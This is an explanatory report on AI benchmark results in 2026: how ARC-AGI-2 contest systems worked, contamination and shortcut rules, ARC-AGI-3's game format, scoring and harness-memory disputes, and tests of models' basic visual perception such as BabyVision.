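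*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading system, which scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard. Several copies of an open-source language model work on a puzzle independently. Each copy acts as an agent, meaning it can write a program, run it on the examples, look at what went wrong and try again. Another agent, the refiner, then inspects their solutions and revises the proposed answers.

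Much of the effort went into fitting the model onto the four graphics cards, which hold 96 gigabytes in total. The model has 176 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and at the usual 16 bits each they would fill about 350 gigabytes. Frieder removed parts of the network and stored most of the remaining numbers at three bits each. One of the submissions also used a model with extra training by trial and error. Frieder concludes that the score came from many such choices together rather than any single one.

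Program search without any neural network has also improved, but far less. Case and Danger's 2026 version, described in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles with 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per puzzle. It reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard when combined with NVARC's 2025 entry, so the two methods probably solve partly different puzzles.

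### Contamination and generated puzzles

Hidden puzzles prevent a model from memorising the answers, but a model can still become familiar with the kind of puzzle. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of Google's model that reasons for longer, the prompt contained grids of digits and mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model's reasoning still referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours ARC assigns to those digits. ARC Prize concluded that ARC material was well represented in what the model had learned. The colour names don't show that the model had seen the hidden puzzles, and ARC Prize could not tell how much the familiarity helped or whether Google had intended it.

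Beger and colleagues tried to measure the benefit in a preliminary experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They replaced the ten digits with symbols such as & and @, which leaves the logic of every puzzle unchanged. Averaged over two runs, the model's score fell from 79% to 65% on public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and from 23% to 15% on public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. They took this as a sign that the model had adapted too closely to the usual digits. Part of the drop may instead occur because models handle grids of punctuation less well than grids of digits. Repeating the swap on unpublished puzzles would help separate the two explanations.

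Training on generated puzzles can inflate scores even if no test item leaks. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, built a generator that combines three kinds of component:

- a layout, such as a hollow yellow rectangle with small red markers around and inside it
- a selector, such as "the objects inside the rectangle"
- an action, such as "turn them green"

Twenty of each would give up to 8,000 combinations. The generator's components can express every puzzle in ConceptARC, an older and easier set of ARC-style puzzles grouped by idea. If a developer trained a model on enough puzzles from such a generator, the test would contain little that was new to the model. Chollet calls this low generalisation difficulty.

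Mondorf and colleagues also found that extra examples can make up for weak rule induction. They trained a small network from scratch on the examples of 1,600 new puzzles. It got 17.6% of the test grids right with three examples per puzzle and 77.4% with 24. The best language model in their study got 63.5% right with three examples. The small network therefore ranked first on accuracy, even though a system that needs 24 examples is poor at the skill that ARC is supposed to test.

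The hidden ARC puzzles are harder to anticipate than this because people write them by hand and give each one a different logic. Still, ARC Prize suspected in 2025 that the public and private puzzles had become similar enough for models to "overfit" to the whole family. NVARC's reliance on generated puzzles fits that suspicion. Frieder's agents fit it less well because they test explicit programs against each puzzle, although the model that writes the programs may have learned some of its ideas from ARC data.

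### Intended rules and shortcuts

A correct grid doesn't reveal which rule produced it, so Beger and colleagues, including Melanie Mitchell, asked models to state their rule as well as fill in the grid. They used ConceptARC, a set of puzzles made to be simpler than the original ARC puzzles, which its designers feared were too hard to be useful (*The ConceptARC Benchmark*, 2023). It covers 16 basic ideas, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different", with 30 test grids for each.

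The team gave all 480 test grids to o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, as text in some runs and as images in others, with and without the option to run Python code. For comparison, they used people's answers and rules from an earlier online study. The researchers then sorted the rules by hand into the intended rule, unintended rules that still fitted the examples, and rules that did not fit them.

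One puzzle resembled the row puzzle above, with the middle colour as the answer. o3 gave the intended rule. Claude proposed finding the digits that stand for the least common colours, sorting them and returning the second smallest, which happened to produce the right grid. In another puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by colour digit and removed the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but failed on the new grid. The digits are arbitrary labels, so no person looking at the coloured picture would have thought of such a rule.

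With text input and Python, o3 got 75.6% of the grids right, slightly more than the 73% for people. But it gave an unintended or incorrect rule for about 27% of its correct grids. That share was also about 27% for Gemini, about 19% for Claude and about 7% for people. If only correct grids with the intended rule count, o3's score falls to about 55%. The human score is between 54% and 68%, because the researchers could not classify 19% of the rules that people gave for correct grids. By this measure, o3 probably did worse than people, though not necessarily by much.

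The pattern reversed when the models worked from images. The table shows the percentage of all 480 test grids for which each model, given images and with Python available, produced a correct grid and stated the intended rule.

| Model | Correct grid | Intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.9% | 14.4% |

When working from images, all three models stated the right rule more often than they applied it correctly. They often misjudged the size of the grid. Running code helped o3 in particular, because o3 could use image-processing software to measure the picture. Without code, it got only 5.6% of the grids right. Accuracy therefore understated the models' grasp of the rules when they worked from images, whereas it overstated their grasp when they worked from text.

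Stated rules are useful evidence only if they reflect how a model reached its answer. Beger and colleagues found that the grid followed from the stated rule in more than 90% of the cases they checked, which is reassuring. Their comparison with people is less secure because the people saw pictures, while the models mostly did best with digits. People who had to work from digits might take the same shortcuts, but nobody has tested this. The models also gave the same type of rule in all three repeats for only a little over half of the puzzles.

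Another way to detect shortcuts is to test the same rule many times, since a shortcut that works on one grid will often fail on the next. Mondorf and colleagues gave ten test grids per puzzle to models whose parameters are public. The best of them, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. In 69% of the puzzles, each of the ten grids was solved by at least one model, so most of the failures were not due to faulty puzzles. A model with an independent 63.5% chance on each grid would solve all ten in about 1% of the puzzles, rather than 23%, so Qwen3.5-27B had probably found a dependable rule for some of them.

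These experiments used o3-era models or fairly small public ones, and the systems that scored above 90% in late 2026 may rely less on shortcuts. Test-time training gives some protection against shortcuts, because swapping the colours breaks any rule that depends on the digits. But high accuracy on the hidden puzzles is not enough to show whether a system uses shortcuts, because a solver needs only one or two correct grids per puzzle.

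### What high scores are evidence for

The offline results of 2026 are the best evidence that machines can infer a rule from examples. The private puzzles had never passed through a company's servers and entrants had to publish their methods, so memorised answers cannot explain how the winning system solved about nine in ten. Chollet and colleagues had already accepted in January 2026 that reasoning systems had some fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

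However, a system does not have to be general to score well. The Tiny Recursive Model, a network with only 7 million parameters that repeatedly revises its answer, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes training a similarly specialised network from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. In the 2026 contest, a network with 76 million parameters reached 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. These networks can only solve grid puzzles and cannot hold a conversation or write a program.

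Accuracy also does not measure how efficiently a system learns. The people who took ARC-AGI-2 had no training in it, while the leading systems had learned from enormous amounts of text and often from many thousands of similar puzzles. In late 2025 ARC Prize predicted that engineering would close the remaining gap in accuracy, but that closing the gap in efficiency would take new scientific ideas. The prediction about accuracy came true within a year. The 2026 scores provide little evidence about the efficiency prediction, because the contest limits the computing power an entry uses during the test but not the amount of data its developers use beforehand.

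Puzzle designers also do part of the solver's work by choosing the relevant examples, supplying the correct answers and making sure that one simple rule connects them. ARC Prize removed this help in ARC-AGI-3, a set of games in which the player must work out both the rules and the goal by acting.

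## Game tests of learning an unfamiliar environment

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 original games, in March 2026, and at first no leading AI model scored above 0.5%. By late November, five models had scored above 97% using their developers' own methods of remembering earlier moves. Without those methods, the best score was 81.2%. Much of the disagreement about these results has therefore been over how much memory a fair test should allow.

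### How a game works

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, takes one action, sees the result and takes another. The controls are some or all of five keys, an undo key and a click on any cell. Nothing changes while the player thinks, so fast reactions don't help. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), designers could not use letters, numbers, pictures of real objects or conventions such as green for "go". They also had to make every game different from existing video games and from the others in the set.

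Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning. AI models were told in the prompt only that they were playing a game, that the goal was "to win", and how to reply.

ARC Prize designed the games to test four abilities, and cd82, a game discussed in its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, involves all four. The player has to copy a target pattern shown in the top-left corner by turning a container and dipping it in paint.

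- Exploration means trying the controls to see what they do. In cd82, one key turns the container and another applies the paint.
- Modelling means combining such observations into a rule that predicts what will happen next, for instance that the container's direction determines which side gets painted.
- Goal-setting means working out what to aim for. The player has to notice the pattern in the corner and guess that it is the target.
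- Planning and execution means choosing a sequence of turns and dips that produces the pattern, and changing the plan if the result is wrong.

Unlike an ARC puzzle, a game offers no solved examples to test a rule against. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) points out that a player generally cannot fully check a theory of an unknown game. The player can compare the theory with everything that has happened so far, but must take more actions to learn about anything else.

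Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones. The first level is an easy tutorial that a player may pass by luck. For the other levels, ARC Prize wanted random play to succeed no more than once in 10,000 tries.

Only 25 of the games are public, and ARC Prize intends them as a demonstration. Another 55 are semi-private, for testing commercial models, and the remaining 55 are fully private, for the annual contest. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly work in different ways, so practice on the public games should help less than it did with the ARC puzzles.

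### The scoring rule

ARC Prize ran a preview contest in the summer of 2025, with three public games and three hidden ones. The winning entry, StochasticGoose, scored 12.58% with a small neural network that predicted which actions would change the image on the screen. Like the runner-up, it tried as many actions as possible, hoping to find a winning combination. The scoring rule for the full test gives little credit for this kind of search.

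A model earns points for a level only by completing it. Its score for the level is the ratio of actions in a human baseline to actions the model took, squared. Only actions in the game count, so reasoning longer between moves does not lower the score. The ratio cannot exceed 1.15 before squaring, which limits the reward for finding a loophole. Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.

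Suppose the human baselines for the five levels are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 actions. An AI model completes the first three levels in 10, 40 and 60 actions and gets stuck on the fourth.

| Level | Human baseline | AI model's actions | Level score | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | not completed | 0 | 4 | 0 |
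| 5 | 50 | not completed | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The model gets 2.25 points out of 15, or 15%, for the game. Even if it had played the first three levels faster than the baseline, it would have scored no more than 40%, because a game score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed (here 6/15). The model's overall score is the average of its game scores.

Very different performances can earn the same overall score. A model that completed every level of every game in twice the baseline number of actions would score 25%. So would a model that matched the baseline in a quarter of the games and completed nothing in the rest. To save money, ARC Prize also stops a model that has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. This hardly affects the scores, since by then the model could earn at most 4% of the level's points.

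The number of actions roughly measures what Chollet's definition of intelligence calls experience. The score does not measure what he calls priors, which would include anything a model learned in training that helps it with such games.

### What "humans score 100%" means

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game completed every level. Many games had six or more successful players, but an average person would not necessarily complete every game. The 135 final games came from 414 candidates, which 486 people tried in total.

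The testers came to a centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions. They received no instructions, had one attempt at each game, and were prompted to stop after 20 minutes. ARC Prize paid them $115 to $140 per session, plus $5 for every game they completed. A typical successful attempt took about eight minutes.

ARC Prize bases the human baseline for each level on only the people who completed it. It ranks them by number of actions and takes the middle person, or the slower of the middle two. An average tester therefore scores well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) uses ARC Prize's records of play to estimate the average tester's score on the public games at 48%. OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure, but a figure well below 100% is unsurprising given how ARC Prize sets the baseline. The average may be lower still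 on the harder hidden games.

### What the spring models got wrong

At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% on the semi-private games, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.10%. The next models from OpenAI and Anthropic, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%. To find out why they scored so low, ARC Prize reviewed 160 recordings of these two models playing. Its staff wrote a correct strategy for each public game, had AI coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

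The models usually identified what an action did but not how to use it to win. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by the fourth step that one key turned the container, and by the sixth it had observed another key applying paint. It never combined the two actions to copy the pattern, and it scored zero.

The models also mistook the games for games from their training data. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. In other games the models brought up Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong, then wasted actions testing rules that didn't apply. Models made a similar mistake in the riddle experiment by Fascendini and colleagues.

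Models sometimes completed a level without correctly identifying how it worked. In a game called ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions using the incorrect theory that clicking teleported its character. That theory was good enough for the first level, but the second required pushing objects and matching shapes. Opus 4.7 still relied on clicking, with the revised theory "click each target to fill it", and made no further progress.

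The two models also failed in different ways, which their scores, all close to zero, did not show. Opus 4.7 quickly settled on a theory, often a wrong one, and acted on it confidently. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities, including some correct ones, but rarely committed to any. In a game about mirrored movement, it identified the mirror effect but then moved from one comparison to another, including Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

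### The argument over memory

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the games in July 2026. ARC Prize's *Results* gives 92.5% for GPT-5.6 on ARC-AGI-2, so skill at finding rules in ready-made examples was not enough to do well in the games. OpenAI reviewed some of the model's attempts and concluded that much of its confusion came from ARC Prize's harness, the software that connected it to the game.

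ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes it had attached to them, but it had to work out much of the game again at every turn. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record when the record exceeded 175,000 characters. A single grid has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold about 42 grids at most, and many levels take longer than that.

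OpenAI then ran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning available from one move to the next, and compaction summarises the older parts of a long conversation instead of deleting them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. It spent less time thinking before each move and kept to its strategies for longer.

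The result suggests that memory loss explains some of the errors from the spring. A model without access to its earlier reasoning may well keep reopening questions it has already answered, as GPT-5.5 did. Memory loss is a less convincing explanation for why Opus 4.7 carried a false theory from one level to the next.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that its harness is a common standard, which leaves out settings specific to one company so that comparisons are fair. The headline's comparison with Opus 5 is also weaker than it looks, because OpenAI's 38.3% was for the easier public games. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2% on the semi-private games with the standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

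Another reason for a plain harness is that software built for the games can contain much of the solution. ARC Prize demonstrated the extreme case with a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a more serious system, in which a model writes a program that simulates the game, checks it against what has happened and uses it to plan. The system scored 98.98% on the public games in July. The researchers ran it with Claude Opus 4.8, used Claude Fable 5 to replay the games in which Opus had scored below 80%, and kept the higher score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists several similar systems, including one that cost only $400 to run, with self-reported scores of 99% to 100%.

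ARC Prize had also tested whether such software works on games its builders have not seen. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried the harnesses on the whole public set. In a variant of one game outside the original three, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. In another game outside the three, it left the score at 0%. ARC Prize took this as clear evidence that specially built harnesses are not a useful way to measure progress towards AGI, although the Duke harness did help with at least one unfamiliar game.

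These are good reasons to exclude software designed for the games, but weaker reasons to exclude OpenAI's two settings, which contain nothing about games and which its customers use for other work. The settings also brought the model's conditions closer to those of the human testers in one respect, since people could remember their own thinking from one move to the next. However, outsiders cannot see the reasoning the model carries forward, and different companies may handle it differently, so a test that allows such settings compares whole products more than models.

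### Two scores for every model

From September 2026, ARC Prize reported results for two setups. In its Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses the developer's tools to compact long conversations. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

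The table gives scores on the semi-private games for some of the leading models of 2026. The October and November scores for the Standard harness come from Faisal's article on the year's results.

| Month | Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
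| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Many reports of GPT-6 Astra's launch compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW had done the same and says the like-for-like figures are 62.7% and 7.8%. That is still an eightfold rise in less than two months.

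Memory affected GPT-6 Astra's scores far more than time spent reasoning did. ARC Prize ran the model at six levels of reasoning effort. Across these levels, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, even with no extended reasoning, and between 17.5% and 62.7% with the Standard harness.

Better memory also made the model cheaper to run. Its best result with the Provider Adapter cost $18,817, while its best with the Standard harness cost $26,098. On games it completed with both at the same level of effort, the model used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter and took less than a third of the time.

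The choice of harness can reverse a ranking. GPT-6.2 Astra beats Claude Fable 5.2 by about two points with the Provider Adapter but trails it by about eleven with the Standard harness. The best scores with the Provider Adapter are now too close to the maximum to show much about which model is better. Scores with the Standard harness still distinguish the models, but they partly reflect how well each model takes notes.

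Some smaller models still do badly on the games. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. In October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81%. The harness may explain part of the gap, as it did for GPT-5.6, but finding a rule by acting may also take abilities that the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles do not test.

### How GPT-6 Astra played

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. Once the leading models figured out how a game worked, they generally played it about as efficiently as people. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient, because even a model that could solve a game might need to explore it for longer.

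By other measures the model was much less efficient. Its best run cost about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus the $5 bonus for each game completed. It also estimated that the electricity equivalent of a tester's brain activity would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game. Comparing these costs is unfair to both sides, because the fee mostly pays for a person's time and the price of a model can fall quickly. But the comparison does show that ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency by the number of moves, not the computation behind them.

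The model's notes in the Standard harness are the best record of how it kept track of a game. In one game with mechanisms of adjustable length, it planned three changes as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", with numbers such as 8 and 10 standing for colours. In another, it used one short line to record the turn, its position, the direction it was facing and that it was carrying nothing. Opus 5 had done something similar in July. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that it translated tasks into algebra and worked out equations for reflections.

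Nobody outside OpenAI knows how far this ability extends. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls its robustness the key question and expects problems in open-ended real-world tasks.

ARC Prize also tested the model in PRO-LONG, a more elaborate harness that let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program for navigation, then added one for combat and one for guards on patrol. Another program compared its predictions with what happened. Such a check could have caught the false theory of ka59 that misled Opus 4.7. But these runs measure the model and its tools together, and the human testers had no code or even a scratchpad.

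### The 2026 contest

ARC Prize's annual contest had a separate track for ARC-AGI-3, in which entries ran offline on the fully private games. Unlike the companies on the official leaderboard, entrants could build software specifically for these games, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of commercial models.

Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. The company's entry for a milestone prize in June, The Duck, used an open-source model with 27 billion parameters. According to ARC Prize, the model repeatedly wrote short programs to examine the grid, took an action and checked the result. When the record grew too long, the software deleted the oldest messages. The team found that its hand-built tools lowered the score and that better underlying models raised it. Similarly, the third-placed entry in June did best with most of its extra features switched off.

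Frieder focused more on memory. Each agent tested an idea about the rules by trying a few actions at a time. It then saved confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful programs in files, which it could consult once the earlier conversation was no longer available. The system did not retrain its model on the test games. It scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard, running on one graphics card for nine hours.

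The contest's best-paper prize also went to work on memory. Alexis Fox and colleagues gave a model a complete record of its observations and actions, and let it search the record with code. These systems show that a fairly small open model can learn unfamiliar games if its developers work out what it should remember. None of them performed well enough to win the $700,000 grand prize.

### Why a perfect score is not proof of AGI

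AI has beaten ARC-AGI-3 by ARC Prize's own criterion, because the best models match or exceed the human baseline for actions on games they have not seen. But ARC Prize said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it maintained this in September when OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra as the start of an AGI era.

Its main reason is that the games are smaller and more orderly than the real world. They all have the same format and few controls. They are also deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and each level has a definite end. A manager who wants to improve morale in an office has none of these advantages. Employees may react differently to the same change, and there is no definite point at which morale is good enough.

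It is also unclear how new the games were to the models. As with the ARC puzzles, a company could generate thousands of practice games in the style of ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize tries to discount scores that come from such training, but outsiders cannot see most of what a commercial model is trained on. If the models had trained on similar games, their low action counts would be weaker evidence that they learned the games while playing.

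ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require a system to come up with new ideas rather than apply existing ones.

The games also require very little visual ability. In ARC Prize's tests, models receive each grid as text, with the colour of every cell already identified, so a model that is poor at interpreting images could still get a perfect score.

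## Tests of basic visual perception

A model given a picture instead of text must work out which shapes and colours are where, and models have often done this badly. In 2024 the best models could not reliably count how many times two lines crossed. By July 2026 some models came close to adults on a test of visual skills that children learn early, but only when the models could run software on the pictures. They still failed other visual tasks that almost everyone finds easy.

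### How a model receives an image

A multimodal model accepts images as well as text. In a common design, software cuts the image into small square patches, and a network called a vision encoder turns each patch into a long list of numbers that also reflects the patches around it. Another layer converts these lists into visual tokens, which the language model can process alongside text tokens. The visual tokens go before the user's question, as *BTS* (2026) describes.

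Fine detail can disappear in this process. Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024), in *Vision language models are blind*, note that OpenAI's GPT-4o, in its high-detail mode, turned each tile of 512 by 512 pixels into 170 visual tokens and used another 85 for the whole image. Each tile token therefore covered about 39 by 39 pixels on average. A three-pixel gap between two circles is tiny at that scale, and training mostly on ordinary photographs does little to make an encoder record it exactly.

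Many encoders also process the picture before the model uses the question. A person asked whether two circles touch looks at the gap between them, but these encoders process the picture the same way whether the question is about the gap or the colour.

Describing the picture in words may not recover what the encoder lost. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) points out that language consists of separate units, whereas much of what people see does not divide neatly into concepts. "Two cups on a wooden table" is an adequate description for many purposes, but no ordinary phrase gives the exact curve of a jigsaw piece, so reasoning in words cannot supply that curve if it is missing from the visual tokens.

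A model can also answer a question about a picture after a researcher deletes the picture's visual tokens, by relying on patterns it learned from text. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which models scored up to 42.9% without the images on MMMU, a set of college-level questions about pictures. A high score on such a test is therefore weak evidence of good perception.

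### Lines and circles in 2024

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues wrote programs that drew lines, circles and other simple shapes, so that knowledge of the world would be almost no help in answering questions about the pictures. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They expected people to answer every question correctly. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

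| Task | Guessing | Average of the four models | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the crossings of two lines (0, 1 or 2) | 33.3 | 56.8 | 75.4 |
| Say whether two circles touch or overlap | 50.0 | 86.7 | 93.6 |
| Name the circled letter in a word | 5.8 | 79.4 | 87.9 |
| Count overlapping circles | 20.0 | 39.4 | 66.5 |
| Count overlapping pentagons | 20.0 | 31.0 | 77.7 |
| Count nested squares | 25.0 | 75.0 | 92.1 |
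| Count the rows and columns of a grid | 4.6 | 47.4 | 74.3 |
| Count the paths between two stations on a map | 33.3 | 48.9 | 58.2 |

The overall average was 58.07%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with 77.84%.

Crowding caused many of the errors. When the researchers moved the overlapping circles apart, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy at counting them rose from 66% to 100%. In the letter task, models could read the whole word but often named a letter next to the circled one.

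The models also made more errors on unfamiliar images. All four usually counted five overlapping circles correctly. With six or more, every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet was nearly always wrong, and 99.74% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's wrong answers were "5". The researchers attribute this to the Olympic logo, which has five rings. The models also did badly on empty grids, which are rare in documents, and much better on grids with a word in each cell, where GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 26% to 53%.

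### BabyVision

Chen and colleagues published BabyVision in January 2026. They chose its tasks from textbooks for children under 12 and from tests of visual development. The 388 questions cover 22 kinds of task in four groups: telling similar shapes apart, following lines, understanding three-dimensional structures and completing visual patterns. The team discarded pictures that required much reading or cultural knowledge and kept a question only if two experts agreed on the answer.

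Sixteen adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree, averaged 94.1% on the whole test. The best model, a preview version of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%. GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 14.2%. No model got more than 20.5% right when counting the blocks in a three-dimensional stack, a task on which the adults made no mistakes.

Eighty children, 20 each aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, took a 20-question version of the test during one class period. Most of the models scored well below the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro did better than the three-year-olds but was about 20 percentage points behind the six-year-olds. That difference is four questions, and all the children came from one school, so the comparison with particular ages is rough. The evidence for a gap between models and adults on the full test is much stronger.

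That gap narrowed within months. In July 2026 Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi, published scores for models that could write and run Python code while they worked. Claude Fable 5 got 90.5% on BabyVision, GPT-5.6 Sol 88.9% and Kimi K3 85.7%. The January models could not use code to enlarge or measure part of a picture, so some of the rise probably comes from the tools. Chen and colleagues had also released the questions publicly, and developers may have trained on them or on similar ones.

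### A line-tracing puzzle

One BabyVision picture shows a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core, each joined by a winding line to one of three coloured rubbish bins. The lines cross, and the task is to say which bin each item goes into. A person can trace the cup's line with a finger through every crossing to the blue bin, then trace the newspaper's line to the yellow bin and the apple core's to the green one.

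Gemini 3 Pro put the cup in the green bin, the newspaper in the yellow bin and the apple core in the blue bin. In its written reasoning, it described the cup's line as running left, curving down around the outside, then going along the bottom and up to the green bin, and the apple core's line as going left and then down to the blue bin. It gave the newspaper the remaining bin, apparently without tracing the newspaper's line.

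Chen and colleagues conclude that the model switched from one line to another where the two crossed. Misreading a single crossing between the cup's line and the apple core's line could explain both errors. Errors compound as they do in long answers, so a solver that takes the right branch at 90% of crossings gets ten in a row right about 35% of the time. Across all puzzles of this type, adults scored 89.5%, GPT-5.2 31.6% and Gemini 3 Pro 13.2%.

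The written reasoning shows where the answer went wrong but is weaker evidence of why, because a model may choose a bin in some other way and then describe a route.

### Clocks and counting

To read a clock with hands, a person must tell the hour hand from the minute hand, judge two angles and combine them. *Lost in Time* (2025) describes this as a complex task that draws on several mental processes. In *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time*, Fu, González and colleagues (2025) studied OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They suspected that its training data contained too few clocks showing different times, and gave it additional training to see whether that would solve the problem. Its performance improved, but tests with different clocks revealed limits to how well models generalised, whereas a child who has learned to read one clock can usually read others.

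Counting remained difficult for the leading models in mid-2026. *An Exam for Active Observers*, published that July, has 17 tasks with five pictures each. The tasks involve scanning a whole picture or following something through it, for instance to count the separate regions in a drawing. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5 did best among six models, with nine correct answers out of 85 (10.6%). Claude Fable 5 got only three right, although it had scored 90.5% on BabyVision using Python.

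A model's counting score depends heavily on the type of picture, so it means little without a description of what the model had to count. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro vs Kimi K3*, a comparison by the computer-vision company Roboflow with results last updated in November 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 71.6 for counting and Kimi K3 scores 46.0. But on four counting tasks in *An Exam for Active Observers*, Gemini 3.1 Pro got only three of 20 pictures right.

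### Lost detail, too little training, or too many words

Giving a model the same puzzle as text is a way to check whether its failures on the visual version come from poor reasoning. The model o3 did much better on Beger and colleagues' grid puzzles as text than as images, so something goes wrong between the image and the reasoning. The image encoder may lose detail, the model may have had too little training on such tasks, or it may be reasoning in words about things that are hard to put into words.

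Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues tested whether the detail was missing from the vision encoders' output. They took the encoders from two small public models and trained a simple classifier on each encoder's output to detect whether two circles overlapped or count how many times two lines crossed. The classifiers were right on at least 99.47% of new pictures. The complete models scored 33% and 38% on the line crossings, close to guessing, and 73% and 84% on the circles.

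In those two models, the encoder kept the necessary detail, but the language model failed to use it. Two other results support this explanation. Changing the image size barely affected the commercial models' accuracy on lines and circles. Among the public models, one with a much larger language model was better at naming circled letters than a small one with the same encoder. But the classifier was trained on thousands of pictures of one kind, and both tasks were very simple, so an encoder that keeps the gap between two large circles may still lose a thin line in a crowded maze.

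If lost detail were the main problem, cropping should help, because an enlarged part of the picture gets more visual tokens. Kimi's table is consistent with this. On ZeroBench, a set of hard visual questions, Python raised the share that Claude Fable 5 solved at least once in five attempts from 23% to 46%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's share from 17% to 35%. On the college-level questions of MMMU-Pro, Python raised their scores by only 5.3 and 1.6 points, respectively. However, a program can also count pixels of one colour or follow a line, so these gains do not show whether cropping helped the models see better or the program replaced their own perception.

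Examining an image more often does not reliably lead to better answers either. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), models answer 161 questions about scientific images and can use code and image-inspection tools. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 59%, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 used the tools 3.6 times as often. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 64%. The questions also require scientific understanding, so not all errors are failures of perception.

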